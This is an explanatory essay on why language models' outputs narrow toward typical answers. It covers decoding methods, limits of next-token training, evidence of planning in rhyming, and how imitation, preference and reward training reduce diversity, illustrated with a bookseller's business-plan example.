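Researchers working with early models noticed that text behaves in a similar way. Beam search searches more widely for a likely text than greedy decoding does, by extending several promising openings at once and keeping the best. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue thousands of web pages using various decoding methods. When they gave it an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, so the model couldn't easily leave a loop.

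Their results for the main methods are below. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was at each step, expressed roughly as a number of equally likely tokens, so low perplexity means predictable text.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share of passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 openings | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Ordinary sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
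| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% |
| Likeliest 40 tokens only, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% |
| Top-p sampling, total of 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |

People's writing was much less predictable than the text that greedy decoding or beam search produced. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so their text seldom stays highly predictable for many words in a row. Ordinary sampling produced text that was too unpredictable. It repeated itself no more than human writing does, but it was often gibberish. The model gave slightly too much probability to each of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, so some were likely to appear in a long passage. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being unsuitable, a 200-token passage has only a 13 per cent chance of containing none.

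Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, was introduced to fix this fault. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) later explained why it works by proving that, with a suitable threshold, every token it keeps could really have come next. The proof guarantees nothing about the discarded tokens, so McBride's objection to truncation still applies.

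Researchers disagreed about why the text was dull. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the likelihood objective, because their models gave too much probability to repeats and frequent words. When they penalized such words during training, even greedy decoding produced livelier text. But the search for the likeliest text also seems partly at fault, since it would go wrong even with a perfect model, as in the coin example. The table is further evidence of this, because the same GPT-2 model almost never looped when the program sampled from it instead.

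Meister and colleagues applied the coin example in a method called locally typical sampling, which selects for tokens whose surprise is close to the expected value under the model's probabilities. In their tests, it matched top-p sampling on quality and produced less repetition. For the bookseller's three openings, the expected surprise is 0.90. Discounts score 0.51, evening events 1.20 and the lending scheme 2.30. Evening events are closest to 0.90, so the method can rank them above discounts, the most likely opening. But the lending scheme is much further from 0.90 than either, so a sampler of this kind would readily discard it too.

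### Ten decisions

The method of drawing text from a model can greatly affect how conventional a longer plan is. Suppose the bookseller's plan consists of ten independent decisions, and the model gives the conventional option in each a probability of 0.7 and an unconventional one 0.3. Greedy decoding always produces the fully conventional plan. With ordinary sampling, the same model produces that plan about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰), and its plans contain an average of three unconventional choices.

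A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of each conventional option from 0.7 to about 0.84, so the fully conventional plan appears about 18.5 per cent of the time. The effect is stronger when there are more unconventional options. If each decision had three, each with a probability of 0.1, the fully conventional plan would still appear 3 per cent of the time under ordinary sampling, but 55 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5.

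This example treats the decisions as independent, but the steps of a real plan have to fit together, so three random departures from the typical choice are mostly mistakes. A consistently unconventional plan needs the unconventional choice in all ten decisions, which independent draws produce about once in 170,000 attempts.

A model that has learned how the decisions depend on one another does far better. Suppose that lending, the first decision, still has a probability of 0.3, but once the plan includes it, each of the nine remaining decisions has a 0.9 chance of suiting it. The complete lending plan then appears in 11.6 per cent of samples. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the probability of lending to about 40 per cent but lowers each later probability from 0.9 to 0.75. The complete plan then appears in only 3 per cent of samples, and the bookseller gets many more plans that start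 with lending and then contradict it. At a temperature of 0.5, the complete plan appears in almost 14 per cent of samples. Extra randomness at every token is therefore a poor substitute for learning which decisions suit each other, and in this example less randomness helps.

A plan may mention the consequences of its central idea before the idea itself. For example, it might open by cancelling the Christmas order, which makes sense only if lending comes later. In principle, a model that predicts one token at a time can produce such plans, because the product of the token probabilities can represent any distribution over whole texts. A perfect model would open with the cancellation as often as lending plans do, and would then make lending very likely. In practice, the model has to learn this from examples, and some researchers think that training on text prediction is a poor way to learn it.

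### What next-token training misses

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built four small tasks to study the problem. They avoided real creative work because people disagree about what is original, and because it is hard to check an idea against a training set the size of the internet.

Two of the tasks use a hidden network, which the model has to infer from examples. In the sibling task, each example names two children and then the parent they share. The researchers compare this to the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever writes the riddle has to start from it. In the triangle task, each example names three points that are all connected to one another. In the other two tasks, which use no stored network, the model has to write a scrambled list of connections that would form a single ring, or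 a single line, if put in order. The researchers relate the first pair of tasks to what Boden calls combining and the second to what she calls exploring. They score a model by the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training examples and different from its other outputs.

Their explanation of why text prediction does badly is easiest to follow in the sibling task. The efficient method is to pick a parent and then two of its children. But in the training text the parent comes after both children, so the model can predict it by looking up the parent they share. Once the model has learned this shortcut, it no longer learns from the examples to choose a parent first. It must instead learn which second child can follow each first child, one pair at a time. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but 245,000 ordered pairs of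 siblings, so the model needs far more examples to learn the same family tree.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two alternatives that make a model predict many tokens together. In teacherless training, the model predicts the whole answer without seeing any of the correct earlier tokens. Diffusion models start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several rounds. A version of Google's Gemma with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored nearly five times as high on the sibling and triangle tasks with teacherless training as with ordinary training. A small diffusion model scored up to five times as high as an ordinary model of similar size. The ordinary models usually failed by reproducing their training examples, although some outputs were invalid or repeated.

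Nagarajan and colleagues also moved the randomness to the start, by putting a meaningless random string before each training example and supplying new strings when they wanted new outputs. The model then gave varied and original answers even with greedy decoding. Without the strings, the Gemma model scored almost zero at every temperature they tried, because it kept giving the same few answers. They suspect that an early random choice lets the model commit to one idea and work it out, instead of having to consider many partial ideas at every token, but they say they don't understand why it works.

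This is the best experimental support for the sceptics' view of text prediction, but it is narrow. The researchers describe the weakness as a need for more data, and expect the gap to shrink with more examples. Teacherless training gave little or no benefit in the smallest models. On a more realistic task, summarising news articles, larger models gained only slightly in diversity and smaller ones didn't gain at all. The novelty the researchers measured is also modest, since every new answer follows the same pattern as the training examples.

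Their argument covers only learning from examples. A model that reasons before answering could name the parent before the children, which is the easy order in the sibling task. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that writing thoughts out is an efficient way to search a very large number of possibilities. They may be right about triangles, where no point naturally comes first. The bookseller's problem looks more like the sibling task, since a model can write "lend books for a monthly fee" in its reasoning and then work out the consequences.

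### Words chosen in advance

Researchers studying the internals of language models have found that some plan ahead without writing out a plan. Rhyming couplets are useful for this research because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising from planning. A model that improvises picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, while a model that plans internally represents the rhyme earlier, and that representation affects the words leading up to it.

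In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers reported clear signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a poem's first line, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the second line began, the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they added the representation of "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model sometimes improvised.

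Several groups have since looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download, and their results don't fully agree. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with one billion to 32 billion parameters, including base models. Altering a model's internal state at the end of the first line could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They then took finished second lines, removed the last word and the whole first line, and let the model complete what was left. Every model returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words in the middle of the line were already leading to it. They conclude that planning of this kind is universal.

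Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter test and found less evidence of planning. Their simplest task asks a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", the model must already represent the word "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80 per cent of the time, and the smallest always wrote "a". With couplets, altering the internal state at the end of the first line gave the larger models a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. These models had the rhyme sound in advance but did little to lead up to it, since the new words in the middle of the second line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old words had.

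*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. In larger models, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. To test whether the models used it, they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of cases. It had almost no effect in any other model, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, because those models kept referring back to the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues usually altered that word's representation, which changes what the next line has to rhyme with but doesn't show that the model had picked an ending. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui could not predict a token eight places ahead any better than from word frequencies alone.

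Together, these experiments show that a system trained to predict the next token can sometimes take account of a later one. They are much weaker evidence about plans. A rhyme is one word, perhaps eight tokens away, and "rabbit" is about the most predictable ending for a line about carrots. Hanna and Ameisen's suggested explanation for the limited planning resembles the argument about siblings. In ordinary training, the correct earlier tokens are always supplied, so the model never has to continue a sentence it prepared badly. Reinforcement learning makes it continue from its own text, and they expect that to reward planning more. They also found that larger models look ahead better, and the largest they tested is small by current standards.

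### What base models produce

Base models, which are trained only to predict text, can give varied answers, so text prediction alone does not seem to make a model always give the same typical answer. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, though 7 was already the most common. The aligned models produced 7 far more often, and by a standard measure most of them were at least ten times further from an even spread than the base model. When asked for ten random numbers in a row, the base model most often produced lists with three repeats, as a truly random process does. The aligned models' lists most often had no repeats, which is also how people tend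 to imagine randomness.

In some games, being predictable makes a player easier to beat. The researchers had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and pick the best reply. A perfectly random player would break even. Per hundred rounds, the larger base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's aligned version lost 50 more. In a hiding game with several hiding places, the base model won about three-quarters of the rounds and the aligned version won 31 per cent.

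Their poetry test comes closer to measuring originality. People compared four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones from the larger base model and two aligned models, and ranked them separately for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the poem ranked most original on all four subjects, but never the one ranked most pleasant, and its poems tended to rank low for overall preference. Its top-ranked poem for originality about coffee concerned adenosine and synapses, while the aligned models wrote about aroma and morning. But the test had only four contests of fifteen poems each, and the judges could not check whether a poem resembled something in the training text.

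The difference extends to larger models and longer texts. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) collected stories from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with models ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Another model labelled each story's setting, genre, main character and five other features, and they measured how varied the labels were. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger aligned models wrote less varied ones. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so if that text pulled models towards the typical answer, the larger base models should have written less varied stories.

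Much of the variety in base models' outputs is of little use to someone who needs a plan. Springer and colleagues note that many of these outputs are poor or off topic, and some of the apparent variety is just failure to do the task. Twenty plans from a base model would probably differ more than twenty from an assistant, but the bookseller would have to discard more of them before finding one she could try.

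## How training on preferences and rewards narrows the range of answers

A base model's range of answers usually shrinks during post-training. One reason is mathematical, since even perfect reward training could produce a model that gives nearly the same answer every time, though real training runs stop well short of that. Raters' preference for familiar text narrows the range further. In the model family that researchers have followed most closely, imitating example answers removed more variety than rewards did, and some of the lost answers were wrong.

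### The best possible result of reward training

Write R(y) for the reward that an answer y earns, π for the trained model's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's. In these symbols, the objective of reward training from the first section is

average R(y) − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

and the probabilities that maximise it are

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by some number Z, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula into the objective turns the objective into

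β log Z − β × D(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the trained model, so the score is highest when the divergence is zero, which means that π equals π*.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. They showed that maximising reward without the penalty makes the model's distribution collapse. Only the penalty preserves any of the original range, so how much survives depends heavily on the penalty's weight, β.

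GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out what the optimum implies for variety. When two answers are compared, Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

Suppose a discount plan and a lending plan would save the bookseller's shop equally well and earn the same reward, but the reference model gives the discount plan 15 times as often. The exponential is then exp(0), which is 1, so the odds stay at 15 to 1 whatever β is, and loosening the penalty doesn't change them. Equal rewards are normal in training on checkable problems, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0. Such training gets rid of bad plans, but at the optimum it doesn't improve the odds of a rare good plan against a common good one.

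Unequal rewards can have a far stronger effect. Suppose the two plans start with equal odds and the discount plan's reward is higher by 0.1. If β is 0.05, the optimum favours the discount plan by e², or about 7 to 1. If β is 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it favours that plan by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1. A gap of 0.1 may be just an error in the reward model's estimate.

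The same arithmetic can favour the unusual plan. If the typical plan starts out 15 times as likely as lending, the two become equally likely when lending's reward is higher by β × log 15, which is about 0.14 when β is 0.05 and less than 0.003 when β is 0.001. Reward training therefore pushes a model towards whichever answer scores best, typical or not, provided the model produces that answer often enough during training for the reward to act on it.

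Every answer that the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, because an exponential is always positive, but that probability can be too small for the answer to appear in practice. If discounts and lending were the only two plans, and the odds against lending were 15 to 1, the bookseller would have a 72 per cent chance of seeing the lending plan at least once in twenty attempts. If the odds were 10⁴³ to 1, a billion people each drawing a billion plans a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have seen it.

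GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to print either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and several random starts, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model printing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the beginning. The optimum explains this only in part, because it would have kept the starting odds between the two numbers. The remaining runs apparently put 2 ahead, which the optimum would never have done, so the path that training takes must matter too.

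### How the likelier answer pulls ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the averaging in "average reward". An answer counts towards the average in proportion to how often the model gives it, so training changes the model's frequent answers faster than its rare ones. They consider an idealised model that picks from a fixed list of answers and learns in tiny steps with no penalty. If p is an answer's current probability, then

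rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where a, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the average reward the model currently earns.

Suppose the model recommends discounts with a probability of 0.6 and lending with a probability of 0.04. Both plans earn a reward of 1, and the remaining 0.36 goes to useless plans that earn 0. The average reward is 0.64, so each good plan beats the average by 0.36. Training pushes the model towards each plan by that advantage multiplied by the plan's probability, which is 0.216 for discounts and only 0.0144 for lending. The odds of discounts over lending therefore start at 15 to 1 and grow, even though the plans are equally good.

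This is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' result that the odds stay the same, because their result concerns where training with a penalty would eventually settle, while Sinha and colleagues describe how a model changes before then. The penalty pulls the odds back towards their starting value. When β is 0.001 or zero, that pull is probably too weak to matter in a run of ordinary length, which would help explain why so many of the runs with 1 and 2 lost one of the numbers altogether.

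Training that stops early enough can keep two equally good plans, so Sinha and colleagues overstate the case for such answers when they call the collapse inevitable. As the useless plans disappear, the average reward rises towards 1 and the advantages of both good plans shrink towards zero, so the odds favouring one over the other grow more and more slowly.

Their most suggestive experiment uses a program that walks across a grid to one of two destinations. Both earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. The researchers trained the program with GRPO, a widely used method that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. The program found both destinations early, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths almost every time. Ideas in language also differ in how many routes lead to them. A model can arrive at the idea of a loyalty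 card from many starting points and describe it in many wordings, but a scheme for lending books has fewer starting points and fewer wordings.

Researchers have proposed other causes of this narrowing. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) cites work that attributes it to biases in the model's architecture or to the cap that common algorithms put on each update. It also proposes that random error gradually builds up and degrades the training target. These explanations are compatible, but nobody has established how much each contributes in a commercial model.

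### Raters who prefer the familiar

The calculations so far treat the reward as a fair measure of quality. Zhang and colleagues add typicality bias to the reward by writing it as

R(y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y)

where α measures how much raters favour text that the reference model finds likely. Since exp(α × log π_ref / β) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

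π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If α equals β, the power is 2, so two equally good plans with starting odds of 15 to 1 end at 225 to 1. The effect resembles sampling at a temperature of 0.5, except that it persists when the temperature is 1. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) makes the bias worse, because α is divided by β.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers addressed the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They used two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to compute each answer's average log-probability per token, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer would get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving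 from fairly untypical to fairly typical text raised an answer's chance of getting the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

The estimate of 0.57 must be rescaled before it goes into the formula, because it is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, α is 0.57 divided by 200, or roughly 0.003. With β at 0.05, odds of 15 to 1 would rise only to about 17 or 18 to 1. With β at 0.001, they would rise to tens of thousands to one. These figures are rough, since developers also rescale rewards in different ways. The bias in the ratings looks real, but how much it narrows a finished model's answers depends on settings that companies rarely publish.

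The comparison also matched the answers only on correctness. One correct answer can be clearer or better organised than another, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to clear writing. Some of the estimated preference for familiar text could therefore be a preference for good writing. Zhang and colleagues checked four other collections of preferences with five base models, and the preferred answer was the more probable one in about 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. They couldn't match the answers on correctness in most of these collections, and in one of the four the rater was GPT-4 instead of a person.

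*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more comparisons would not remove a bias that raters share. It also reports that collapse is not guaranteed, since with some models and data the answers are too varied rather than too alike.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find out which stage of training narrows the range of answers. The researchers used versions of Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model that either summarised Reddit posts or followed general instructions. For each of 500 inputs, they drew 16 outputs from a model trained only to imitate examples and 16 from one also trained on preferences, with β at 0.05 for the summaries. The preference-trained model's outputs were much more alike, although it coped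 better with unfamiliar kinds of input. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later found that imitation and reward training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of finished answers.

Studies like these could not easily separate the effects of a training method from those of its data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, came closer by using Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. The 13 models they tested all have seven billion parameters and descend from the same base model by three training routes.

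For the Think models, the developers trained the base model to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on rewards for answers that a program could check. For the Instruct models, they started from the Think model after its imitation stage and trained it on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning, before the preference and reward stages. For the RL-Zero models, they trained the base model directly on rewards. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Its objective has the same optimum as the formula above.

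Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, including school mathematics, programming, news summaries, short stories and questions about contested values, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. To measure differences in meaning, they used another program to convert each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and averaged the distances between the lists. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

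| Models | Imitation | Preferences | Rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The largest loss of variety came from imitation training. A model trained this way reproduces the variety in its examples, and solutions from two aligned models vary little.

The Instruct models' 38 per cent loss at the imitation stage is a partial recovery, because they started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader mix of sources, but acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. Preference training then removed much of what the Instruct models had regained. It removed little from the Think models, which had little left to lose, and both routes ended at nearly the same level.

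The RL-Zero result is a useful check on the theory. The developers used no penalty for straying from the base model in the reward stage, so the objective did nothing to preserve its range of answers. Yet the RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of that range on average and at least 71 per cent on every task. One reason is probably that training stopped far from any optimum. The models answered only 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for the finished Think model. Many of the tasks also had little to do with what the rewards measured. Rewards could reduce diversity substantially on tasks to which they applied closely. On the mathematics problems, the Instruct model lost 37 per cent of the base model's diversity during the reward stage.

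The story results are more relevant to planning. Karouzos and colleagues estimated the effective number of clearly different stories among the 16 each model wrote per prompt. The estimate was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Readers might not notice this narrowing, because the wording became more varied as the content converged. The Think model scored 0.80 for variety of phrasing, compared with 0.23 for the base model.

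The narrower models' stories also beat the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. This shows that quality can rise as diversity falls, but the margin may overstate the difference in quality. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, had itself been through post-training and may favour the kind of writing that such training rewards. The base model is also easy to beat because it often fails to do what the prompt asks. RL-Zero models kept practically all of the base model's variety in stories and won about half of their comparisons with it.

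Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning models give similar answers because they always reason in the same way first. They gave the Think models an empty block of reasoning, which made them answer at once. Accuracy dropped sharply in mathematics and programming, but the answers were about as similar as before. Variety rose slightly in the stories and in a test of following precise instructions, but by far less than training had reduced it. The test is somewhat artificial because the models had not been trained to answer without reasoning, but it suggests that the narrowing comes from what the model has learned rather than from reasoning before it answers.

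### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some of the variety that training removes is not worth keeping, because it comes from wrong answers. If a model answers a sum 16 times and gets it right 8 times, the 8 wrong answers may all be different, which makes the set look varied. Once the model gets the sum right 15 times out of 16, most of that variety is gone.

For the six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If post-training reduces the diversity of all the answers by 0.20 and that of the correct answers by 0.05, a quarter of the fall is real narrowing and the rest comes from the removal of mistakes. In their results, real narrowing accounted for 83 per cent of the fall in the instruction-following test, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent in one programming test and less than 10 per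 cent in another. On the school mathematics problems, even the base model gave the equivalent of only 1.7 different correct answers, which left little room for narrowing.

This method doesn't work for the stories or for business plans because no checker can sort good ones from bad. An assistant may stop offering the bookseller a certain kind of plan because such plans are foolish or because they were unfamiliar to the raters.

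In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) combined quality and diversity in a single score. They gave models 108 programming tasks that specified the input but left open what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if they returned different results on at least one test input. They compared base, imitation-trained and preference-trained models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

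Among valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than models that had only imitated examples. But they wrote so many more valid programs that their combined score was higher, and all the kinds of post-training beat the base models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bookseller asks each kind of model for 32 plans. A base model might give her 8 usable plans, 7 of them different. An assistant might give her 28 usable plans, and although half of them are repeats, she still has 14 different plans to consider, twice as many as from the base model.

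Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in stories for 100 prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini to score both quality and similarity. Their result is closer to the Olmo 3 study's than it might seem, because in both, the aligned models' stories were more alike than the base model's before adjusting for quality. The researchers differ in how they count the base model's failures.

Which count matters depends on what the user wants. The assistant is the better choice for a user who wants a dozen sensible options. But if training has made excellent plans much less likely, the assistant's higher rate of sensible plans is little help in finding a rare excellent one. Shypula and colleagues' test can't detect that loss, because it counts any program that runs as good enough.

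### One method per problem

Long training on rewards for correct answers can make whole methods of solving a problem hard to reach. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) define a strategy as a group of attempts that each training step tends to strengthen or weaken together. This definition roughly matches what people mean by a method. When they had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sort correct solutions to mathematics problems by method, solutions that used the same method were much more closely linked in training than those that used different ones.

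Huang and colleagues trained small Qwen and Phi models with five versions of this kind of reward training. Accuracy on contest mathematics rose for a while and then, in many runs, fell suddenly. They explain the fall with two theorems. Under conditions that resemble ordinary training, nearly all the probability for a given problem ends up on a single strategy. But a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate across problems with many different answers. Accuracy collapses when training reduces the number of strategies below that minimum.

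Adding a fixed penalty for straying didn't reliably prevent this. A third theorem explains that the optimum still puts almost all the probability on the best strategy if its lead in reward is large enough compared with β. For example, if two strategies start out equally likely and the lead is five times β, the better one ends with a probability of more than 99 per cent. Training that deliberately kept several methods in use avoided the fall, which supports the paper's explanation, though its models had at most seven billion parameters.

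The models did not show the same late drop on a set of difficult science questions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the format, which offers only four possible answers to each question. Their theorem about the minimum number of strategies doesn't apply to so few answers. A multiple-choice score could therefore stay high while a model loses alternative methods. That matters for planning, where people often need a second approach because the first has failed.

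### When a default becomes a limit

A model that always gives the same kind of answer by default might still give another kind when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training removes that ability too. Their questions were about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one end of a scale of values, such as individualism to collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one end, then tested them on held-out questions, including all those about work and family.

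The default changed almost at once. With training by imitation, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions after seeing only a small part of the training data. Their ability to take the other side on request declined more gradually as training continued, and in the runs with a penalty it declined further as the penalty weakened. This decline occurred with imitation, reward training and DPO. The ability lasted longer when the models had to answer in their own words. Some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, but further training reduced this as well.

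Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were unable or unwilling to follow the request. They described one of the two outlooks and asked the models which option matched it. When a model failed to follow a request, it usually failed this simpler question too, and only a small share of the failures looked like refusals. Extra training on the matching question alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. The models apparently either still had the knowledge needed to take the other side or could recover it with little training.

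The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, and they do not claim that it represents commercial models, which are trained for many aims at once. They also did not test business advice. If training on conventional plans had the same effect, the bookseller could still get an unusual plan by asking for one, as long as the training pressure was mild. Under stronger pressure, the model might offer her a loyalty card as its unconventional idea, because it could no longer distinguish its unconventional plans from its conventional ones.

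## How similar the answers are when measured

Language models' answers to an open-ended question are more alike than people's answers, although the difference is smaller than the best-known study suggested. Much of the similarity in that study arose because all the answers addressed the same question, which makes people's answers alike too. Researchers have since compared models with people and with the web, using several measures, and still found the models less varied.

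### Scoring similarity and counting ideas

The lists of numbers that the Olmo 3 study used to compare the meanings of answers are called embeddings. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a program represents the bookseller's loyalty card as (4, 3), a student discount as (3, 4) and the lending scheme as (5, 0). To get the cosine, multiply the matching numbers, add the products and divide by the lengths of the two arrows, which are all 5 here:

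card and student discount: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96

card and lending scheme: (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / 25 = 0.80

student discount and lending scheme: (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.60

The average similarity is 0.79. Researchers usually judge a model's diversity by this kind of average, taken over its repeated answers to a question. But the average doesn't distinguish this set, which has two near-duplicates and one different idea, from three moderately similar plans that could also produce 0.79. The number also doesn't mean much until we know what plainly different ideas score.

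Researchers can instead sort the answers by idea and count the ideas. A plain count would give an idea that appeared once in a thousand answers the same weight as the favourite, so they often use the effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is an idea's share of the answers and the sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, borrowed the formula from ecologists, who apply it to species. If discounts, evening events and lending each made up a third of the bookseller's plans, the effective number would be 3. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 and the effective number is about 2.5. With shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is about 1.1, even though all three ideas still appear. A model that scores 10 on this scale has twice the variety of one that scores 5.

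Very different sets of answers can have nearly the same effective number. If one idea has 85 per cent of the answers and fifteen others have 1 per cent each, the effective number is 2.3, close to the 2 that two equally common ideas would give. A bookseller who kept asking would eventually get sixteen plans from the first set but only two from the second, so researchers need to report each idea's share as well. Someone also has to decide which answers express the same idea, since a loyalty card and a student discount could be two ideas or two versions of one.

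### The Artificial Hivemind

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered about 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots. More than half asked for creative writing, and about 15 per cent asked for ideas. In the main experiment, 25 models each gave 50 answers to each of 100 questions from this set, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Some answers from different models shared whole phrases, and in one case two models gave identical answers. The 50 most similar of all 1,250 answers to a question came from about eight models on average. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own way of answering.

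The researchers also tested whether automatic scorers give similar scores to different answers that are equally good. They had 25 people rate each answer in a set of 15 for each of 50 questions, then compared the ratings with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Some drop was inevitable, because any two sets of scores correlate less well when the items barely differ. But if reward models do give different scores to answers that people value equally, training will favour one answer over another for no good reason.

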